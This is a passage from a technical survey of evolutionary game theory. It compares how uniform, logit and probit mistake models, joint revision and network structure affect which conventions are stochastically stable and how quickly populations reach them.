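| (5, 60) | 0.27 | 1.46 | 3.59 | 12.31 |
| (12, 20) | 0.17 | 1.50 | 4.34 | 4.50 |
| (36, 1) | 0.37 | 1.69 | 7.92 | 15.18 |

Making mistakes intentional shifts the stable contract from (12, 20) to (5, 60), which has the largest product of payoffs, when mistakes are uniform, but from (5, 60) to (12, 20) when they follow the logit rule. At (5, 60), the side that gets 5 has little to lose by demanding more, so the contract is easy to upset. The resistance to leaving it is 3.75 whether or not mistakes are intentional. Under the standard logit rule, the resistance to leaving (12, 20) is only 3, because members of the side that gets 12 can mistakenly choose the contract that would give them 5. Intentional mistakes exclude this path and raise the resistance to 11.43.

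### The solutions compared

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions coincide on the frontier x²/4 + y² = 1. They differ on the frontier y = 1 − x²/4, which also allows payoffs of up to 2 for tenants and 1 for landlords. The table gives the division each rule selects there, with the tenant's payoff first.

| Mistakes | Demand game | Contract game |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nash (1.15, 0.67): Young; Binmore and colleagues | Kalai–Smorodinsky (1.24, 0.62): Young; Binmore and colleagues |
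| Uniform, intentional | Nash (1.15, 0.67): Naidu and colleagues | Nash (1.15, 0.67): Naidu and colleagues |
| Logit | Nash (1.15, 0.67): Hwang and Rey-Bellet | Logit bargaining solution (1.00, 0.75): Hwang and colleagues |
| Logit, intentional | (f/x)² = −f′ (1.03, 0.74): Hwang and Rey-Bellet | Egalitarian (0.83, 0.83): Hwang and colleagues |

In the demand game, three of the four rules select the Nash solution. In the contract game, each rule selects a different solution, so predictions depend more on how people make mistakes.

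These results assume that the two populations are the same size. Naidu and colleagues find that, with N tenants and M landlords, uniform intentional mistakes in the demand game select the division that maximizes x^M × y^N, which favors the smaller group. On the frontier x²/4 + y² = 1, having twice as many tenants as landlords changes the division from (1.41, 0.71) to (1.15, 0.82).

Naidu and colleagues also connect the two games with a parameter λ. When demands are compatible but leave something over, each side gets a fraction λ of its demand. The contract game has λ = 0 and the demand game has λ = 1. If giving way by one step would cost landlords a fraction r of their payoff, the share of tenants who must demand more is

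[(1 − λ) + λr] / [(2 − λ) − (1 − λ)r].

The same formula gives the share of landlords who must demand more, with r as the fraction that tenants would lose. The share increases with r, so the two shares are equal when both sides would lose the same fraction. Uniform intentional mistakes therefore select the Nash solution for every λ.

Under the intentional logit rule, each cost is a share multiplied by the payoff, x or f(x), that agents lose when they err. For any fixed λ below 1, both shares approach (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) as the grid becomes finer and r goes to zero. The costs are then equal only when x = f(x), so the egalitarian solution is stable. The condition (f/x)² = −f′ applies only when λ is exactly 1. Even a small penalty for asking too little changes the solution if the grid is fine enough for the penalty to outweigh the loss from conceding one step.

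## How the form of mistakes and the timing of revisions change the result

In the contract game, four models of mistakes select four different divisions. The selected convention can also depend on the model when a single population plays an ordinary coordination game with as few as three strategies.

### A game in which the two rules disagree

| Payoff of playing | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
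|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Strategy 2 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

Everyone is best off at convention 2, but strategy 1 risk-dominates both others, by 10 to 9 against strategy 2 and 5 to 4 against strategy 3. The game has the marginal bandwagon property and a mixed equilibrium for every subset of its strategies, so the exit theorem applies.

| Escape | Loss L_ij | Share who must switch | Direct cost R_ij |
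|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 10 | 52.6% | 2.63 |
| 1 to 3 | 5 | 55.6% | 1.39 |
| 2 to 1 | 9 | 47.4% | 2.13 |
| 2 to 3 | 13 | 68.4% | 4.45 |
| 3 to 1 | 4 | 44.4% | 0.89 |
| 3 to 2 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.95 |

Under uniform mistakes only the shares matter, and convention 1 is stable because strategy 1 risk-dominates every rival.

Under the logit rule, the minimum-resistance tree rooted at convention 1 has direct arrows from 2 and 3 to 1, with a total resistance of 3.02. The minimum-resistance tree rooted at convention 3 runs from 2 to 1 to 3 and has a resistance of 3.52. The tree that runs from 1 to 3 to 2 has a resistance of only 2.34, so convention 2 is stochastically stable. With 100 agents and β = 1, the population is roughly exp(68) times as likely to be at convention 2 as at convention 1.

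The two rules give different results because of the route from convention 1 to convention 2 through convention 3. Going from 1 to 3 takes slightly more mistakes than going from 1 to 2, but the average loss per mistake is 2.5 instead of 5. From convention 3, the worst for the population, less than a third of the population has to make a mistake to reach convention 2, the best. Without strategy 3, convention 1 would be stable under both rules.

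The simplest radius-based tests do not identify the stochastically stable convention in this game. The lowest-resistance transitions form a loop between conventions 1 and 3, while convention 2, which has the largest radius, lies outside it. The radius–coradius test also fails, because the lowest-resistance path from convention 1 to convention 2, which passes through the mixed equilibrium of 1 and 3, has a resistance of 2.24, more than convention 2's radius of 2.13. Ellison's modified coradius test selects convention 2, because subtracting the radius of convention 3 from the resistance of the two-stage path leaves 1.45, which is less than 2.13.

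The logit rule and uniform mistakes select different conventions over a range of payoffs. As the payoff from coordinating on strategy 2 rises from a low value, the logit rule begins to select convention 2 at about 11.3, whereas uniform mistakes select convention 1 until the payoff reaches 14.

Sandholm and Staudigl compare the two rules in their family of games, where the three conventions have payoffs of 7, 6 and 5 and strategy 2 gets 2 − q against strategy 1. Raising the skew q makes it harder to move from convention 1 to convention 2 and easier to move back. Convention 3 is never stable. The table gives the lowest total resistance of any tree rooted at each of the other two conventions.

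| q | Uniform: root 1 | Uniform: root 2 | Logit: root 1 | Logit: root 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 2.70 | 2.39 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 2.52 | 2.39 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 2.34 | 2.39 |

The stable convention changes from 2 to 1 at q = 1 under uniform mistakes, but only at q = 3.4 under the logit rule. Once q exceeds 1, the easiest way out of convention 1 leads to convention 3 and requires half the population to err, at an average loss of 2.5 per mistake. Leaving convention 2 for convention 1 requires a smaller share, 6/(11 + q), but at an average loss of 3. This larger loss keeps convention 2 stable under the logit rule for q between 1 and 3.4, even though fewer mistakes are enough to upset it.

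### When every rule selects the same convention

With two strategies and payoffs linear in the population state, all noisy best-response rules select the risk-dominant convention. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, finds the exact condition under which these rules agree when payoffs may be nonlinear.

Let c(d) be the resistance of a mistake that gives up a payoff of d. For positive d, it is 1 under uniform mistakes, d under the logit rule and d²/4 under the probit rule, which adds normally distributed shocks to payoffs. The resistance to leaving a convention is the sum of c(d) over the states in its basin, so the rules differ in how much large payoff losses add to it.

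In one of Sandholm's examples, the selected strategy depends on the form of mistakes. Strategy A's payoff is higher by 1 until two thirds of the population plays strategy B, after which B's is higher by k. The unlikelihood of leaving A's convention is ⅔c(1), and that of leaving B's is ⅓c(k). Uniform mistakes make c constant, so they always select A. The logit rule selects B if k exceeds 2, and the probit rule selects B if k exceeds √2. If k is 1.7, for example, only the probit rule selects B.

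The logit rule can select a different strategy from both uniform mistakes and the probit rule, even though its cost function lies between theirs. Suppose that A's payoff exceeds B's by 7 until a ninth of the population plays B and then by 1 until two thirds do, after which B's payoff exceeds A's by 4.1. Uniform mistakes select A because its basin of attraction is larger. The probit rule also selects A, because it counts a lead of 7 as 49 times a lead of 1. The logit rule selects B because it multiplies each lead by the range of population shares over which it holds, which gives B a total of 1.37 and A a total of 1.33.

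The rules all select the same strategy only if one strategy is stochastically dominant. Sandholm calls strategy A stochastically dominant if, for every a ≥ 0, the set of states where A's payoff exceeds B's by more than a is at least as large as the set where B's exceeds A's by more than a. Risk dominance is the special case a = 0. In the altered Stag Hunt, hare has the higher payoff in slightly more states than stag, but stag's payoff is higher by more than 2 in 24% of states and hare's in none, so neither strategy is stochastically dominant.

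Sandholm proves that a convention is stable under every noisy best-response rule, allowing for ties in cost, if and only if its strategy is stochastically dominant. The proof divides the cost function c into layers. Each increase in c at a loss of a adds to the cost of leaving a convention in proportion to the number of states where its strategy leads by more than a. If A has at least as many such states as B at every a, leaving A's convention costs at least as much as leaving B's under every rule. If B has more at some a, a rule that assigns a high enough cost to losses above a will select B.

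The theorem applies only to games with two strategies, and to rules under which a larger loss never makes a mistake more likely. In the 10–13–6 game, payoffs are linear and strategy 1 risk-dominates every other strategy, yet the rules select different outcomes.

### Probit choice with more strategies

Sandholm credits Myatt and Wallace's *A multinomial probit model of stochastic evolution* (2003) with a game in which probit choice and uniform mistakes select different equilibria. With more than two strategies, the cost of a probit mistake can also depend on the payoff of a third strategy.

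To choose an inferior strategy, an agent must receive shocks that make it look at least as good as every other. When the variance of the shocks is small, the most likely such combination is the one with the smallest sum of squares. It raises the inferior strategy's apparent payoff and lowers those of its strongest rivals until they all meet at their average. The cost is half the sum of squared shocks,

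½ Σ_k (π_k − average)²,

where the sum and the average include only the strategies whose payoffs the shocks have to move. Dokumacı and Sandholm (2011), in *Large deviations and multinomial probit choice*, corrected an earlier formula by Myatt and Wallace for these costs.

Suppose that the best strategy has a payoff of 6 and an agent adopts one with a payoff of 0. Under probit choice, if the third strategy has a very low payoff, two shocks of size 3 are enough and the cost is 9. If the third strategy also has a payoff of 6, the shocks must lower two payoffs by 2 and raise the other by 4, and the cost is 12. Under the logit rule, the cost is 6 in both cases. Probit choice therefore makes it relatively harder to follow a border between two basins, where two strategies tie for best.

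### Mistake rates that vary with the state

A more basic objection, from Bergin and Lipman's *Evolution with state-dependent mutations* (1996), is that a suitable choice of mistake rates can make any strict convention stable if the rates may depend on the population state without restriction.

In the game that pays 3 for coordinating on strategy 1 and 2 for coordinating on strategy 2, upsetting convention 1 takes mistakes by 60% of the population, and upsetting convention 2 takes 40%. If agents err with probability ε in the basin of convention 1 but with probability ε² in the basin of convention 2, each mistake in the second basin counts twice. The resistance to leaving is then 0.8 for convention 2 and 0.6 for convention 1, so convention 2 becomes stochastically stable, although all mistakes still vanish as ε goes to zero. With any number of conventions, making mistakes rare enough in one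 basin makes its convention stochastically stable. This raises the basin's radius above its coradius, since paths into the basin have no more resistance than before.

Theorists have responded by restricting how mistake rates may vary. Blume (2003), in *How noise matters*, let these rates depend on the state only through the payoff difference between the strategies, and Sandholm's theorem uses the same class of rules. An agent who faces the same payoffs in two states must then err at the same rate in both. This rules out Bergin and Lipman's construction, but the selected convention can still depend on the rule, as Sandholm's examples show.

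In *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, Ille lets both the error rate and the number of past interactions that agents sample depend on the loss from a mistake. In games with two players and two strategies, this selects the same state as constant rates do if the payoff matrix has a form of symmetry, or if error rates and sample sizes depend only on relative losses. Otherwise the predictions may differ.

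The objection is more serious if people have a reason to be more careful at one convention than at another. In the game with payoffs of 3 and 2, the resistances to leaving the two conventions under logit choice are 0.9 and 0.4. The result reverses only if β is more than 2.25 times as high in the basin of convention 2 as in the basin of convention 1. If the same people make similar decisions at both conventions, such a large difference needs an explanation. It is more plausible if people have better information or more time to decide at one of them.

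The set of available strategies can matter as much as the mistake rates. Suppose we add a third strategy that always gives a lower payoff than strategy 2.

| Payoff of playing | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 0 | 2 | 27 |
| Strategy 3 | −1 | −1 | 26 |

Nobody has a good reason to play strategy 3, but once 10% of the population plays it by mistake at convention 1, strategy 2 becomes the best reply. Under the logit rule, the resistance to leaving convention 1 is then 0.25, compared with 0.9 without strategy 3. The resistance to leaving convention 2 is still 0.4, because strategy 3 only increases strategy 2's lead over strategy 1. Convention 2 is therefore stochastically stable under the logit rule, as it is under uniform mistakes. Leaving out a strategy because nobody would choose it deliberately may change the prediction.

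### Populations that mix choice rules

Real populations probably do not follow a single rule. *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) gives conditions under which a convention remains stable when agents use different rules, or when one agent uses different rules at different times.

The argument builds on a theorem by Peski (2010). With two strategies, A and B, Peski compares pairs of states in which everyone who plays B in one state plays A in the other. The process is asymmetric towards A if, for every such pair, switches to B from the first state are never more likely than the corresponding switches to A from the second. The convention in which everyone plays A is then stochastically stable.

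Suppose that coordinating on A gives a payoff of 3, coordinating on B gives 2, and each person adds up the payoffs from five neighbors. Someone who plays A while four neighbors play A and one plays B loses 4 × 3 − 2 = 10 by switching to B. Someone who plays B while four neighbors play B and one plays A loses only 4 × 2 − 3 = 5 by switching to A, and would lose even less if more neighbors played A. The logit rule is therefore asymmetric towards A here, and the same comparison works for any number of neighbors when A is risk-dominant. Peski used the theorem to show that risk dominance implies stability on any network under both uniform and payoff-dependent mistakes, although under uniform mistakes other states may also be stable on some networks.

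Newton proves that asymmetry still holds when an agent alternates between asymmetric rules, when different agents follow different ones, and when agents sometimes revise separately and sometimes together. The proofs use the fact that the resistance of a transition is the resistance of the easiest way to bring it about, and taking the smaller of two asymmetric resistances preserves the asymmetry. A population could therefore include agents who follow the logit rule, agents who err uniformly and agents who copy the highest earner, provided that every rule favors the same convention. The condition for favoring a convention differs between rules. For best-response rules it may be risk dominance, while for some imitative rules it concerns which convention gives the higher payoff.

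Newton's analysis covers two strategies, but the definition extends to more if B stands for any strategy other than A. The 10–13–6 game fails this stricter requirement under the logit rule. An agent who switches from convention 1 to strategy 3 loses 5 in payoff, while one who switches from convention 2 to strategy 1 loses 9. Under uniform mistakes, each of these steps counts as one mistake.

All these agents respond only to the current state. Nax and Newton extend the results on risk dominance to agents who reason several steps ahead about one another's choices.

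### Several agents revising at once

In the model so far, one agent revises in each period. *The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010) allows any specification of who revises when. In each period a randomly drawn set of players revises, and each of them applies the logit rule to the strategies the others were playing before the revision.

The cost of such a joint step, which Alós-Ferrer and Netzer call its waste, is the sum of the payoffs its members give up relative to their best replies:

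W(s, s′, J) = Σ_{j∈J} [max u_j(·, s₋ⱼ) − u_j(s′_j, s₋ⱼ)].

Here J is the revising set, s and s′ list everyone's strategies before and after the step, and s₋ⱼ lists the strategies of everyone except j. If several revising sets could produce the same step, the step's waste is the smallest value among them. In a revision tree, every arrow is a step that some revising set can take. The usual tree theorem still holds, with each arrow weighted by its waste, but letting agents revise together adds arrows, and these can change which tree has the least total waste.

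A game with three players shows how. All three receive the same payoff, which depends on how many of them play B.

| Number playing B | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −7 |
| 3 | 2 |

Since the players' payoffs are identical, the common payoff is a potential function, and it is highest when everyone plays A. When players revise one at a time, leaving this state requires a total loss of 10. The first player to deviate loses 2 and the second loses 8, after which the third does best by following. Leaving the state in which everyone plays B requires a loss of only 9, all from the first deviation, because the other players then gain by following. The state in which everyone plays A is therefore stochastically stable.

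If any group of players may revise together, two players can switch from A to B at the same time. Each gives up only 2, because neither takes the other's switch into account. The third player's best reply is then B, so the total payoff loss in moving from everyone playing A to everyone playing B is 4 instead of 10. Joint revision does not reduce the loss in the other direction, because everyone who deviates from B gives up 9. The stable state is now the one in which everyone plays B, even though it has the lower potential.

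*General Revision Protocols in Best Response Algorithms for Potential Games* (Bosshard, 2016) describes a similar three-player game by Coucheney and colleagues, in which players revise either alone or all together. The tree rooted at the state with the highest potential has a total resistance of 9, and the tree rooted at the other equilibrium has a total resistance of 6.

With only two players, this reversal cannot happen in a potential game. Suppose that both have the payoff F and jump together from equilibrium (a, b) to equilibrium (a′, b′). They give up

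2F(a, b) − F(a′, b) − F(a, b′).

When they jump back, the two players give up 2F(a′, b′) minus the same two terms. They therefore always give up more when they jump away from the equilibrium with the higher potential. Bosshard reports the general result that the potential maximizers remain the only stable states when two players may revise either separately or together.

Even when players revise one at a time, the potential identifies the stable state only if it matches payoff changes exactly. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer show that the result fails for weighted potential games, in which each player's payoff changes are a fixed positive multiple of the changes in the potential. In the modified standards game with one supplier and one manufacturer, for example, convention 1 has the higher weighted potential, but the logit rule selects convention 2 because the rule depends on the actual losses.

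### What survives a change in timing

In coordination games with the marginal bandwagon property, the timing of revisions can affect which convention is stable, but it normally cannot make a state that isn't a convention stable. This follows from a general theorem in Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2016), *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*. The theorem applies if players who switch to best replies one at a time can reach a strict equilibrium from every state, and if each player sometimes revises alone. In a strict equilibrium, any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff.

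A tree rooted at a state that is not a strict equilibrium cannot have minimum waste. To prove this, we add a path of best replies from the root to a strict equilibrium, which adds no waste. We then remove the old arrows out of the states along the path, including the one out of the strict equilibrium. This leaves a tree rooted at that equilibrium. Leaving a strict equilibrium always creates waste, so the new tree has less waste than the old one.

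Strictness matters because players who are indifferent can move together to a worse state. Suppose two players each get 1 unless both play B, in which case each gets 0. When both play A, each is indifferent between A and B, so if they can revise together, both may switch to B. All four states are then stable, including the one where both get 0. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer use this example, also due to Coucheney and colleagues, to correct a theorem in their 2010 paper that omitted a condition ruling out such ties.

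The requirement that players sometimes revise alone matters too. If two people who want to coordinate start with different strategies and always revise together, each keeps switching to the strategy the other has just abandoned. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) shows that in two-player potential games with random payoffs and enough actions, simultaneous best replies typically lead quickly to such a cycle between two states. With three or more players, the paper's simulations usually reach an equilibrium instead.

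Alós-Ferrer and Netzer's *Robust stochastic stability* gives a stronger result for two-strategy coordination games. It calls a state robustly stable if it is stable however revision opportunities arise and however agents break ties. It adapts the radius–coradius test to this definition and shows that, under the logit rule, the selection of potential maximizers is robust in symmetric, supermodular games with two actions. In such games, each switch to an action makes the next one more attractive, so the total loss is smaller when agents err in sequence than when they err together. In the three-player game, by contrast, the first deviation to B raised the loss from the second from 2 to 8, so the total loss was smaller when agents erred together.

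The same reasoning applies to the direct escapes in larger coordination games. In the 10–13–6 game, going from convention 1 to convention 3 has a resistance of 1.39 per agent if agents err one after another. If the agents who err all do so at once, each gives up the full 5 and the resistance is 2.78. Joint moves by agents who play different strategies might still lower the resistance, so this does not prove that the stable convention of every such game is robust.

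Penna (2015), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, finds that joint revision is far more disruptive when people want to avoid one another. If players each place a job on one of several identical machines and dislike crowded ones, everyone on a busy machine may move to the same quiet one at once. If any group may revise together and there is one job fewer than would fill the machines evenly, every allocation is stable, including the one that puts all the jobs on a single machine.

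When players share the cost of a network link, they benefit from choosing the same one. Penna shows that if they all travel between the same two points and one of the parallel links is cheapest, they settle on that link even when any group may revise at the same time. This result does not extend to players who start from different points. The stable states may then have a higher total cost than under one-at-a-time revision, and some are not equilibria.

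### The order of limits

Most of the results so far let mistakes vanish before the population grows. One could instead let the population grow at a fixed noise level and then reduce the noise. In *Muddling through* (1997), Binmore and Samuelson argued that this order suits most economic applications better, because populations are large and mistakes are not extremely rare.

When agents imitate one another and only occasionally experiment, the result depends on whether experiments become rare before or after the population grows large. Suppose the only equilibrium is a mixture of two strategies. If everyone plays the same strategy, nobody can imitate the other one, so only an experiment can reintroduce it. If experiments become rare first, the population spends nearly all its time in these uniform states. If the population grows large first, someone is always experimenting, and the population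 stays near the mixture.

Sandholm proves that this cannot happen under noisy best-response rules with two strategies. The state can then move only one step up or down a line, and the stationary distribution is a product of ratios of neighboring transition probabilities. For the logit rule and a large population of size n, this gives approximately

(1/(βn)) ln[μ(x)/μ(0)] = ∫₀ˣ [payoff lead of strategy 1 at y] dy + h(x)/β,

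where x is the share of agents who play strategy 1 and

h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

The integral adds up payoff leads, as in the triangle calculation. The other term reflects the number of ways to divide the agents between the strategies. As in potential games, it disappears as β grows. The limit is the same whether mistakes vanish first, the population grows first, or both happen together. Sandholm shows this for the entire stationary distribution, not just the stable state, and for uniform mistakes and probit choice as well as the logit rule.

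With more strategies, no such product formula is available in general, though one exists for the logit rule in potential games, where the order of the two limits again makes no difference. In games without a potential, the transition costs of Sandholm and Staudigl and the exit theorem of Hwang and Rey-Bellet both assume that mistakes vanish first. If the population grows first, β is still finite when we look for the most likely escape path. The cost of a path then also depends on chance variation in who revises and how many of them err, and this part of the cost need not cancel when we compare paths with different strategies. Whether both orders lead to the same predictions is open in general. The selection of convention 2 in the 10–13–6 game is therefore proved only for the case where mistakes vanish before the population grows.

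## How long selection takes

A population that starts at the wrong convention has to leave it before the long-run prediction applies. Under the logit rule, the expected time to leave grows like exp(β × n × r), where r is the convention's radius. Sandholm and Staudigl establish this link between exit costs and exit times for any number of strategies, taking the limit as mistakes vanish before the limit as the population grows.

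In the game with coordination payoffs of 3 and 2, convention 1 has a radius of 0.9. With 100 agents and β = 1, the factor is e^90, or about 10^39 revisions. If every agent revises once a day, this takes more than 10^34 years. Convention 2 has a radius of 0.4, and its factor of e^40 revisions would take about six trillion years. Doubling the population squares both factors.

Ellison (1993) raised this objection in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*. When everyone interacts with everyone and mistakes are uniform, the expected time to reach the risk-dominant convention grows exponentially with the population. Ellison concluded that history determines the outcome in such populations.

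The same paper contains a reply for the case in which agents interact only with a few neighbors. Suppose agents stand in a circle and each plays the 3–2 game with both neighbors. An agent with one neighbor on each strategy does better with strategy 1, so two adjacent agents on strategy 1 have no reason to leave it, and the agents next to them do better by switching to it. A single mistake can start such a cluster however large the population is, and clusters form in many places at once.

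A second reply keeps the assumption that everyone interacts with everyone, but drops the assumption that mistakes are extremely rare.

### Why the exponential formula can mislead

The formula exp(β × n × r) applies when β is large, and it greatly overstates the wait at β = 1. Upsetting convention 2 takes mistakes by any 40 of the 100 agents, and there are about e^65 such groups. In the stationary distribution, the state with 40 agents on strategy 1 is therefore about e^25 times as likely as convention 2, despite the factor of e^−40 from the lost payoffs. At β = 4, the lost payoffs contribute a factor of e^−160, which far outweighs the e^65 groups, so the wait is astronomically long.

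*Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2016) gives a criterion that puts an upper limit on the expected wait at β = 1. If the probability that a reviser picks a strategy exceeds the strategy's share by at least c whenever that share is at most one half, the share rises on average by at least c/n per revision. The expected wait for a majority is then at most 1/c revisions per agent. In the 3–2 game the smallest excess for strategy 1 is 0.069, so a population of 100 that starts at convention 2 needs on average at most about 15 revisions per agent, or 1,500 in all, instead of e^40. Leaving convention 1 still takes very long, though the number of revisions is nearer e^30 than e^90.

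### When the inferior convention disappears

Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, work out how much noise this requires. A status quo strategy B pays 1 when two people coordinate on it, an innovation A pays 1 + α, and failing to coordinate pays nothing. Any two-strategy coordination game takes this form once β is rescaled. If a share x of the population plays A, a reviser picks A with probability

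f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(β[1 − (2 + α)x])).

At the start nobody plays A. A reviser then chooses A with probability ε = 1/(1 + e^β), the initial error rate. In a large population, chance variation averages out and the share x of adopters changes at the rate f(x) − x, with time measured in revisions per agent.

The graph of f is S-shaped. With little noise, it crosses the 45-degree line near zero, at an intermediate tipping point and near one. The population gets stuck at the lowest crossing because on average as many agents abandon A there as adopt it. More noise, or a larger α, raises the lower part of the curve until the lowest crossing and the tipping point merge and vanish. Average behavior then moves the population away from the inferior convention, without an unlikely run of mistakes.

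At the exact threshold the curve just touches the line, so f(x) = x and the slope of f is 1. These two conditions become

β = ln((1 − x)/x) + 1/(1 − x) and 2 + α = 1/(βx(1 − x)).

Kreindler and Young also derive a simpler sufficient condition. For β above 2, selection is fast if

α > (e^(β−1) + 4 − e)/β − 2.

For β of 2 or less, which means an initial error rate of at least 12%, any positive α is enough.

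| Initial error rate | β | Exact threshold for α | Sufficient value of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 2% | 3.89 | 2.90 | 2.96 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 6.15 | 6.20 |

If the innovation's advantage is above the threshold, the expected wait for a majority to adopt it stays below a fixed number of revisions per agent, whatever the population size. Below the threshold, the wait grows exponentially with the population. The required advantage rises steeply as mistakes become rarer. At a 5% error rate, the innovation has to be 1.74 times as good as the status quo, and at 1%, about seven times as good. The strength of this reply therefore depends on β, which experiments can estimate.

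The 3–2 game has α = 0.5, and rescaling it to give B a payoff of 1 doubles β. Convention 2 disappears once the original β falls below about 1.38. At that threshold, revisers at Convention 2 err 6% of the time.

For an initial error rate of about 5%, Kreindler and Young report waits of 20 to 50 revisions per agent, similar to those Ellison found for local interaction. The wait depends heavily on how far α lies above the threshold. In the equation for average behavior with a 5% error rate, adopters reach a majority after about 30 revisions per agent when α is 0.8, 13 when it is 1, and 5 when it is 2. Just above the threshold, adoption nearly stalls because the curve passes very close to the 45-degree line, and the wait is inversely proportional to the square root of α's distance from the threshold.

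Limited information speeds up adoption. Suppose each reviser observes only d randomly chosen agents, with d at least 3. If α exceeds d − 2, a single adopter in the sample makes A the best reply, and selection is fast at every noise level. When d is 3, the innovation only has to be more than twice as good as the status quo.

The noise can represent differences in taste as well as mistakes. Kreindler and Young point out that a large population behaves the same way if people choose without error but have fixed personal tastes for A or B, drawn from the extreme-value distribution. Some people then adopt early because they like the innovation for its own sake.

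Fast selection also gives a weaker prediction than stochastic stability, because the population never settles exactly at a convention when noise persists. The share of the population using the favored strategy depends on β and α. An innovation that is twice as good ends up with more than 99% of the population at a 5% error rate, while one that is 10% better ends up with about 79% at β = 2.

### Networks

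Montanari and Saberi (2010), in *The spread of innovations in social networks*, study logit choice between two strategies when people interact only with their neighbors on a network. They return to the limit of vanishing noise and estimate the time until everyone has adopted the risk-dominant strategy, starting from the worst possible state. This time is roughly exp(2βΓ), where Γ depends on the network.

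| Network | How Γ changes with the number of agents |
|---|---|
| Random, with at least three links per agent | Grows at least in proportion to n |
| Geographic, with links only to nearby agents | Stays below a fixed bound |
| Small world, with mostly short extra links | Grows at least like ln n / ln ln n |
| Small world, with many long extra links | Grows at least in proportion to n |

The results for random and small-world networks hold only if the payoff advantage is small enough. A small-world network here is a grid that links neighbors, with some extra random links that are less likely between nodes that are farther apart.

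Long-range links slow the adoption of a new convention, although they speed up the spread of a disease. A single contact can pass on an infection, but a person adopts a new convention only when enough neighbors have. When people are linked only to those nearby, a compact group of adopters has most of its links inside the group. In a random network, every group of up to half the population has many links to outsiders, whose influence leads its members to return to the status quo.

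The wait can be long even when Γ is bounded, because exp(2βΓ) grows without limit as mistakes vanish. If β is very large, the first adopter alone takes a very long time to appear. But Montanari and Saberi's simulations of small-world networks show the predicted differences already when β is about 1.

With noise held at a moderate level, adoption can be fast on any network. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, assume that agents respond to the share of their neighbors who have adopted. Adopters may be spread unevenly, so that some agents have many adopting neighbors and others have none. To cover the worst case, Kreindler and Young replace f with the highest convex curve that nowhere exceeds it. By Jensen's inequality, the average probability of choosing A is at least the height of this curve at the average share of adopters. If the curve lies above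 one half by an amount m when half the population has adopted, the expected wait is at most 1/m revisions per agent. (For networks in which some agents have more links than others, the target is half of all link ends, not half of all agents.)

This bound applies on every network if the initial error rate is at least 5% and the payoff gain is above 83%. With an error rate of 5% and α = 2, the wait is at most 55 revisions per agent, compared with about 5 when everyone interacts with everyone. In Kreindler and Young's example, a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one. If people reconsider once a week and initially err one time in ten, the model predicts wide adoption within seven months on any network.

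Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues extend the guarantee to networks that change over time and to one-way links in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (2019). They replace the response curve with a straight line below it, so that at each revision the agent either tosses a biased coin or copies a random neighbor. Choices can then be traced back to independent coin tosses in any network. The greater generality makes the bound looser. For the response curve with a 5% error rate and α = 2, it is about 320 revisions per agent.

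Fast adoption does not always last. In a star network, where everyone is linked only to a central agent, the others tend to follow once the center adopts, but Arieli and colleagues show that a single mistake by the center can undo the change just as quickly. In large networks where everyone has the same number of links, the expected time that adoption lasts grows exponentially with the population.

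### Mixing times and temporary stability

Auletta, Ferraioli, Pasquale, Persiano and other computer scientists have studied the mixing time of logit dynamics, which is the number of revisions needed for the state's probability distribution to be close to the stationary distribution, whatever the starting state. This is a stricter standard than reaching a majority once.

*Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) shows that potential games mix quickly when β is small enough. In one of its network coordination games, the mixing time is at least of order e^(2δβ) and at most of order e^(2δβ) n ln n, where δ is a payoff difference and n is the number of players, so it grows exponentially in β but not in n. When every player has a dominant strategy, the mixing time stays bounded as β grows because the players have no inferior convention to escape.

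If mixing takes too long, the stationary distribution is a poor guide to behavior in the meantime, so *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) describes play before the long run arrives. With two players and two strategies, the mixing time is of order 1 + e^(βδ), where δ is the smaller of the two losses from deviating. For each starting state, a temporary distribution describes play to within an error of η from about ln(1/η) revisions until about η(1 + e^(βδ)). With δ = 2, β = 5 and an error of 1%, and leaving out constant factors, it applies from about the 5th revision to the 220th. This temporary distribution depends on where play began, as Ellison's objection would suggest.

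### More than two strategies

With three or more strategies, extra noise no longer guarantees fast selection. Ellison and colleagues study games in which players receive a positive payoff if they coordinate and zero otherwise. Suppose that coordinating on strategy 1 gives a payoff of 3 and coordinating on strategy 2 or 3 gives 1. By their sufficient condition, a majority adopts strategy 1 quickly if β is between about 0.78 and 1.92. If β is above 6.2, the population can get stuck at convention 2. If β is below 0.32, choices are so close to random that strategy 1 does not quickly win a majority. Their results do not determine what happens for the values in between. They also show that if the payoffs from coordinating are too similar, no value of β produces a majority quickly.

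Arieli and colleagues consider several competing technologies, each with its own basic payoff plus a bonus for coordinating. Under logit and probit choice, a player is least likely to adopt the best technology when all the neighbors who have not adopted it use the second-best one. The bound for two strategies therefore applies to this worst case.

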